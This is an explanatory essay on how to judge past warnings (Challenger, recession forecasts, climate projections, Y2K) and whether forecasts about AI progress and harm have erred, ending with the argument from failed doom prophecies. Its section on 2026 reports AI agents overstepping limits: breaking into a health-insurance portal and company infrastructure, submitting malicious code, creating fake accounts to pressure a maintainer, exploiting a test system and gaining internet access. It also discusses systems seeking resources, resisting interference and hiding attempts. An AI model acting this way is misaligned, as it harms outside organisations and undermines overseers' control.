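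These cases show how long a true warning can be ignored and how many people can die as a result, but not how often this happens, because the agency chose cases that had gone wrong. The editors did ask industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner write that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, but they are comparing four false alarms that passed a strict test with a set of misses that nobody counted by any similar rule.

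The same event can also count as both an ignored warning and a false alarm. The first volume treated mad cow disease as an ignored warning because British officials had assured the public that beef was safe. The list of 88 includes it as an alleged false alarm, with the verdict unsettled. The early warnings were right that people could catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. But about 180 people in Britain died of it, far fewer than the more than 100,000 that some estimates around 2000 had allowed for.

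Before the Challenger disaster, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, sharply criticized the difference. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* points out that at the managers' odds, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Among earlier rockets, 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. Allowing for early design faults, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair estimate for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100.

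Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's rubber seals on several earlier flights. Officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable, which Feynman compared to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the programme. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

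$$0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$$

The managers' figure therefore made the run of successes only about 1.3 times as likely as the engineers' figure did. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two is about 39 per cent on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'. Feynman suspected that the managers were exaggerating for an audience inside or outside NASA, so their figure may not reflect what they believed.

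### Recessions

Economists publish growth forecasts every month for the same countries, so researchers can count every warning and miss. An, Jalles and Loungani did this in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), using data from 63 countries for 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, and used the average forecast of private economists. These are the results for forecasts made in April for the following year.

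| | Forecast of a fall | No forecast of a fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recession came** | 5 | 148 | 153 |
| **No recession** | 8 | 1,145 | 1,153 |

Economists missed 97 per cent of the recessions in the sample, yet eight of their 13 warnings, or 62 per cent, were false. Whether they seem alarmist or complacent therefore depends on whether one looks only at the warnings or only at the recessions. The warnings were still somewhat informative, since a recession followed 38 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent of all the years in the sample.

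The forecasts improved as a recession approached. By October of the recession year, economists had recognised 118 of the 153 recessions, with 33 false calls. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than the private forecasters. An and colleagues found that in April of the recession year, the IMF was predicting a little over half of the recessions. A count by the economist Brigden, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), found that in the spring of a downturn year it was predicting fewer than a quarter of the downturns that happened. The choice of countries may explain some of the difference, since Brigden included places as small as Nauru.

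Missing 97 per cent of recessions doesn't prove that economists are optimists. If an economy grows by 3.5 per cent in a normal year and shrinks by 3 per cent in a recession, a forecaster who sees a 40 per cent chance of recession and publishes the average outcome will predict growth of 0.9 per cent. If the recession comes, the forecaster will appear to have missed it. The forecast turns negative only when the forecaster puts the chance of recession above 54 per cent. Economists who rarely have enough evidence to be that confident will miss nearly every recession without being biased.

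Economists also underestimated booms. In December of a boom year, their forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. This suggests that they have trouble predicting anything unusual, good or bad. An and colleagues think lack of information explains more of the failure than lack of incentive. There is also some sign of optimism, since forecasts averaged over all years started too high and gradually fell over the following two years. But the 2009 slump hit many countries at once, so that single surprise may account for part of the decline.

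### Global warming as a running test

Climate scientists have published numerical projections since about 1970, and many are now old enough to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 of them with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with the observations within the margin of error, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

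A projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong or because the modeller guesses wrongly how much carbon dioxide people will emit. To separate these errors, Hausfather's team calculated how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

$$\text{implied warming} = F_{2\times} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature and $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing, the extra energy that human influences add to the climate. $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a modeller expected forcing to rise by 0.6 watts per square metre in a decade and temperature by 0.3°C, but they rose by 0.4 watts and 0.2°C. The projected warming was 50 per cent too high, but both pairs of figures imply that doubling carbon dioxide causes 1.85°C of warming, so the physics was right.

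By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with the observations. This is the fairer test of climate science, but predicting how hot it would get also required predicting emissions, and only ten projections agreed with the observations when errors in emissions were counted. The 17 projections were also not all independent, because three came from a single model published in 1988. Still, some projections were too high and others too low, which would not be expected if climate scientists consistently exaggerated or played down the warming.

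The picture has become less clear since. In December 2025 Hausfather compared newer models with the temperature record in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. The latest generation shows about 25 per cent more warming since 1970 than has occurred, because some of its models are much more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Older generations fit the long-run trend better but show less warming than occurred over the past 15 years, when the world warmed about 0.4°C per decade. Hausfather thinks natural variation probably caused part of the recent rise, and that it is too early to say which models are right. In 2012 the models looked too warm because warming seemed to have slowed, but that gap later mostly disappeared. RealClimate (2026) describes statistical evidence that warming has sped up, but adds that the models had projected this for around now.

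Official climate projections may yet prove too optimistic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave less weight to the most sensitive models in its projections because they had simulated more warming than occurred. *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official* (Aris, 2026) reports that researchers at ETH Zurich found a reason to trust those models more. Natural variation had held temperatures down between 1981 and 2014, the period scientists had used to judge them. The researchers now expect about 25 per cent more warming than the official projections for the same emissions. The lead researcher, Gergana Gyuleva, said that the result needs confirmation from other evidence.

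In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists generally err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Sea level was one of their main examples. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC also left the gases released by thawing permafrost out of its projections, which made the projections too low.

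Over a longer period, the sea-level forecasts look better. In 1996 the IPCC's most likely figure for sea-level rise over about the next three decades was 8 centimetres, and satellites have since measured 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre. Brysse and colleagues note that the first IPCC report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. The reviews they rely on share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations.

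A contributor to RealClimate (2019) was unconvinced by the thesis and thought the examples showed a preference for what scientists can quantify. If scientists can't model how an ice sheet breaks up, they leave the break-up out of the forecast. This could produce the same underestimates without any dislike of drama. There is fair evidence that scientists underestimated ice loss, but not that they underestimated average warming, though the latest dispute is not yet settled.

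### Scoring a warning that people heeded

When people act on a warning and the harm doesn't come, researchers have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They can model a world in which nobody acted, or find people who didn't act and see how they fared.

The ozone layer is the best case for modelling what would have happened if a warning had been ignored. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to these gases being phased out. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the treaty, in which production of the gases grew by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds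 of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065.

The size of that loss depends on the assumed growth, and some companies might have switched to other chemicals anyway. But the warning doesn't rest on the simulation alone, since the damage had begun before governments acted and the ozone layer started to recover once emissions fell. (It is on the list of 88 alleged false alarms, where Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk.)

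The year 2000 computer bug allows a comparison between those who prepared and those who didn't. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But Italy, Russia and South Korea, which started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, also had few serious failures. Many small American firms did nothing and came to little harm. The predictions of general collapse were therefore almost certainly false alarms, and much of the spending was probably unnecessary.

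The comparison somewhat understates what the repairs achieved. Countries that spent little often used software that American suppliers had already corrected, and because they started late, they could learn which systems needed attention. Some missed faults did damage. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so misstated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

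With good records, one could score such a warning by how far off it was. Suppose 5 in 1,000 firms that checked their computers had a serious failure, compared with 25 in 1,000 similar firms that didn't check. Checking prevented about 20 failures per 1,000 firms, so the danger was real. But a consultant who had predicted serious failures at 400 in 1,000 unchecked firms would have overstated the rate by a factor of 16.

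## Which way have forecasts about AI erred so far?

Since about 2021, careful forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, at least on standard tests. Specific warnings of harm have a more mixed record. Some of the best-known warnings were followed by little of the harm they predicted, but warnings about hacking and about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) overstepping their limits came true in 2026.

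### A tournament about catastrophe

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

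Four of those questions asked how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
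| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse on every test. On each of the four tests, the experts had given the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65. But better language models raised all the scores at once, so the experts' real advantage is probably closer to the ratio for a single test. A year earlier, other forecasters had also underestimated AI. They expected it to score 57 per cent on MMLU in 2022, and it scored 68 per cent, which they had considered very unlikely.

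The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green technology, however. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general enthusiasm for technology.

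Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score well on questions about rare disasters until one happens, but it can never predict one.

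Long-run forecasts are much harder to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates for 2100 from a forecasting tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100, from any cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

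The groups disagreed most about AI, which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction. Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, but this is weak evidence that they also underestimated its dangers, because accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, from AI or anything else. The lack of correlation doesn't vindicate the low estimates either. The settled questions included only four AI tests, so they hardly show whether people who understood AI's progress also understood its risks.

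Outlook may also have affected the answers. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for engineered diseases and nuclear war. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the institute asked members of the public for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. People used to working with probabilities are probably less sensitive to the wording, but the tournament did not test this.

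### How experts have revised their forecasts

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 experts make new forecasts about once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2040. It happened in November 2026, when mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The early date doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong, but if the experts had spread that probability evenly over the years, they would have put the chance of its happening so soon at only about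 5 per cent.

The panel's expectations of AI have risen slightly. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The public's ratings hardly changed, but the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between those two groups.

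The 2026 survey also asked about a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then estimate the length of task at which an AI succeeds with a given reliability. An AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of two hours is one that should succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert two hours. (The AI itself may finish much faster.)

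When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

The forecast now looks much too low. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's update of 20 November showed that the best models can complete tasks that take people about a working week. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it is 50 per cent, we can make a rough estimate of the 80 per cent horizon using the earlier model GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Dividing a 40-hour week by the same ratio gives about 7 hours, twice what the panel expected. If the week-long figure already refers to 80 per cent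 success, the panel's forecast was even further off.

The panel seems to have missed an acceleration. Its forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gives almost exactly that as the historical rate, but he had already found a doubling time of about four and a half months for 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. Simple extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, but here its accuracy depended on which years a forecaster extrapolated from.

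Even people who expected rapid progress have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the 50 per cent horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative, although the margin of error on that measurement ran from 5 to 66 hours. In August Cotra checked ten other predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics and roughly on schedule in practical organisation, where no AI had come close to planning a wedding by itself.

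*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a larger forecasting error, on problems that AI must answer without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons on these problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

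### Forecasts that came too soon

Many earlier forecasts erred the other way, expecting AI to progress faster than it did. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the champion until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

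More recently, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Of the five forecasts on its list that had been settled by September 2026, only one came true. But the list covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also counts as a failure the March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that AI did so at Anthropic itself by September 2026, about a year after that deadline.

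*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster early progress than occurred. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that its trend line implied an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. At the time of the comment, GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. The measurement of just over three hours in May 2026 suggests that AI was about half a year behind the scenario's trend line.

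Larger collections of forecasts show less error in either direction. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, pooled the AI questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no evidence of bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close to what happened, even though half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would end extremely badly.

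| Measure | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

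Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the survey gives little reason to prefer either group's long-run view.

### Test scores and useful work

Forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores and still expect too much of it at work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that need judgment. One was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that, on Epoch AI's own work, none of six leading models met the standard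 Epoch expects of employees.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from the tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. *AI 2027*'s projections are more than 100 times as long. This is strong evidence that a one-week horizon doesn't mean AI can do a week of anybody's job, as METR itself warns. The finding that forecasters underestimated AI's performance on the tests still stands, since their forecasts were about the tests.

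The horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that they could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

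### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose spoke of "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates", because companies keep releasing new systems without the world ending. This charge is about particular warnings rather than predictions of doom in general, so we can examine their content.

The most famous warnings about AI contain no deadline that has passed. Neither the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause nor the one-sentence statement on extinction risk two months later gave a date for disaster. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. It is therefore too early to judge whether these warnings were accurate or false alarms.

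Critics also tend to count calls for regulation as predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The rules covered models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations. Publicly available models had already passed that threshold, and no catastrophe followed. The group had not predicted one, and it can be sensible to want precautions against an unlikely disaster. But setting the threshold so low gave the public some reason to discount the next threshold proposed.

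In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. These fears were much smaller than catastrophe, though people now often cite the decision as a failed prediction of one. OpenAI also said it was unsure whether withholding the model was right. When it released the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, though criminals did later use stronger models for such purposes.

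In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most severe global risk of the next two years, with elections a particular concern. That same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. But Meta said after the year's major elections that AI content had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated, and researchers found no good evidence that AI had changed a national result. The warning was right that people would try to mislead voters with AI, but it greatly overestimated the effect.

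**Persuasion.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. His prediction about AI's ability has held up well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The evidence for harm is weaker, at least for secret manipulation, the form people fear most. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot quietly argued against people's opinions on an economic policy. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after one openly persuasive conversation.

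**Biological weapons.** Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that there was a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. Experts underestimated how quickly part of this risk would develop. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most experts expected AI to match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving only after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Epoch's respondents gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this risk to "high" during 2025, but it did.

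But OpenAI first used that rating as a precaution, without definite proof that its model could help a novice do severe harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) later reported a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. AI evidently learned the theory sooner than experts expected, while its practical help to beginners remained small or hard to detect. The trial used models from two years after Amodei spoke, and newer ones may do better. No large AI-assisted attack is publicly known, so his warning has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

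### The break-ins of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). OpenAI's own infrastructure was breached on 19 July during a test of hacking skills, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). Also in July, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* that no harm resulted.

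Researchers had warned of this kind of behaviour for years. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist interference, because both help it succeed. In September 2024 OpenAI described a small real example. Its o1 model found that the target in a hacking exercise had failed to start, so it used a misconfigured part of the testing system to restart it and get the answer. These warnings described the mechanism well but did not predict when an agent would break into an outside organisation or how much damage it would do. The most precise relevant forecast comes from Epoch's survey, in which the median respondent gave a 65 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for autonomous behaviour from low to medium in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, though a company's rating is only a rough guide to what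 its agents will do.

The best warning about criminals' use of AI came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which said in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. On the British government's scale, that phrase means a probability of at least about 95 per cent. In May 2025 the centre extended the forecast to 2027. In November 2026 it reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind.

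The same agency made this forecast and judged the result, but outside evidence gives its conclusion some support. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, at least eight times the rate in the spring. Investigators think many of them involved AI, but this is not proven. If anything, even worried forecasters were too calm about hacking, since Epoch's respondents underestimated AI's score on hacking tasks by 20 points.

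| Claim | What happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: AI test scores by 2025 | Scores were much higher | Expected too little |
| LEAP, 2026: a 3.4-hour horizon by the end of the year | 3.1 hours by May, probably at least 7 by November | Expected too little |
| Epoch's respondents: 2025 test scores | Mostly close | Little error, except on hacking |
| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists in about five years | Hospitals still needed radiologists | Expected too much |
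| *AI 2027*: a four-hour horizon by the end of 2025 | About half a year late | Expected too much |
| OpenAI, 2019: misuse of GPT-2 | Little evidence of any | Too alarmed |
| World Economic Forum, 2024: AI misinformation in elections | Some fakes, no clear effect on results | Too alarmed |
| Altman, 2023: superhuman persuasion | AI beat expert persuaders by 2026 | Little error about ability |
| Biology experts: virology test passed after 2030 | Passed in early 2025 | Too calm |
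| Amodei, 2023: AI enables biological attacks in two to three years | No known large attack | Not settled |
| Omohundro, 2008: AI systems seek resources and access | Break-ins in 2026, with little damage | Right in kind, but no date |
| National Cyber Security Centre, 2024 and 2025: more cyberattacks | Marked rise in autumn 2026 | Little error |

### What small harms can show about a large one

The break-ins are evidence about catastrophe only to the extent that they were more likely in a world heading for one. Suppose that break-ins like these had a 95 per cent chance of happening by 2026 if advanced AI will eventually escape human control, and perhaps a 60 per cent chance if it will stay manageable, because engineers make mistakes with every new technology. On these invented figures, the break-ins are only about 1.6 times as likely if AI will escape control, so they support the worriers'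 view only weakly. An absence of break-ins would have been much stronger evidence against that view, because it would have been eight times as likely if AI will stay manageable (40 per cent against 5).

A small harm is also better evidence about a large one when both have the same cause. The damaged seals on early shuttle flights were an excellent warning about Challenger because a worse case of the same fault destroyed it. Fake recordings of politicians are very weak evidence about whether people could lose control of AI, so the quiet elections of 2024 offer little reassurance about that risk. An agent that breaks into a computer system to finish a task is closer to what Omohundro described. But to cause a catastrophe, such agents would also have to defeat people trying to stop them.

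So far people have been able to stop AI systems when something went wrong. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it halted training of its most capable models for eleven days in September after one gained limited access to the internet, and that training now runs without a live connection. Small failures like this give engineers the kind of feedback that flood victims and airport screeners learn from, and may make a large failure less likely. But they would give false comfort if a later system could hide its first serious attempt, because engineers would then have no small failure to learn from.

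## Do failed predictions of doom count against predictions of AI catastrophe?

AI has not caused a catastrophe, so nobody can yet check the gravest warnings about it against results. Sceptics point to older warnings instead. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls the cry that the end is nigh one of humanity's oldest. In 2023 the magazine Reason listed failed prophecies, including the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell's 2002 prediction that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction. It advised readers to take fears of AI "with a grain of salt". *Will AI Destroy the World?* recalls the automation panic of the 1960s and makes the more modest claim that this time could be different, "but we would bet against it".

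### The argument

Mueller, Recht and the writer Ben Landau-Taylor each supply part of a stronger argument. Mueller lists failed predictions. Between the world wars Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1982 Jonathan Schell wrote in *The Fate of the Earth* that people would soon have to choose between destroying themselves and abolishing nuclear weapons. They did neither, and the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and now about AI.

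Recht argues that such forecasts persuade people because charts and simulations make a fear look objective and keep anyone without technical training from arguing with them. He traces this approach from Ehrlich's rough arithmetic, through the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, to *AI 2027*.

Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) describes how these fears spread. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, usually with sound reasoning. Some of them then give a vivid account of it happening within a decade or two, though they have much weaker grounds for that timing. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the account without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

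Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. For a century, respected people have predicted that some technology or trend would soon destroy civilisation.
2. None of these predictions has come true.
3. People made and believed them largely for reasons other than good evidence, such as shock at a recent war, trust in computer models and a taste for dramatic stories.
4. Predictions of AI catastrophe spread for the same reasons.
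5. So the fact that respected people predict an AI catastrophe is little reason to expect one.

This conclusion is only about the warnings. If a smoke alarm goes off every night whether or not there is a fire, the sound is no evidence of a fire, but it is no evidence that the house is safe either. To conclude that AI won't cause a catastrophe, a sceptic also needs an independent reason to think the danger is small. Landau-Taylor more or less accepts this, since he says we need to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

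### How badly did the forecasts of war fail?

Premise 2 is true of civilisation as a whole, but it leaves out catastrophes that civilisation survived. Baldwin gave his warning in 1932, and the next war began seven years later. Landau-Taylor estimates that it killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, but he was right that a war was coming and that aircraft would destroy cities. Someone who dismissed him as an alarmist and expected peace would have made a much worse mistake.

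The forecasts of nuclear war failed more completely, at least the confident ones. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so rival powers have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If we treat the risk as the same every year, the chance of getting through that time without a nuclear war is

$$0.90^{77} \approx 0.0003 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.99^{77} \approx 0.46$$

for an annual risk of 10 per cent and 1 per cent respectively. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against anyone who thought that nuclear war was nearly certain within a decade or two. It says little against someone who put the risk at 1 per cent a year, although that would still make a nuclear war more likely than not over 80 years.

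Some of the forecasts on these lists have not failed, because they depend on conditions that have not been met. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described bombs that would use cobalt to spread deadly fallout for years. In the 1980s other scientists warned of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests around the world. Landau-Taylor gives reasons to doubt both. Weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere faster than the nuclear winter models predicted. Those reasons deserve weight, but the absence of a nuclear winter is not evidence against the forecast, because nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945. Many warnings about AI are likewise about what would happen if somebody built a system far more capable than people without knowing how to control it, which nobody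 has yet done.

### Can one false alarm discredit another?

In 2024, Scott Alexander replied to a cruder version of the argument, in which someone cites a single fear that did not come true and concludes that AI will be fine too. He was responding to the example of coffee, which kings once thought dangerous. He considered several interpretations of the comparison and found them all weak.

A failed prediction of doom might serve as proof that worried people can be wrong. But that refutes only someone who is completely certain of doom, and few people are. Anyone less certain already accepts that doom might not happen, so the proof gives them no reason to reconsider, just as someone who expects to lose the lottery has no reason to reconsider on hearing that a stranger once won it.

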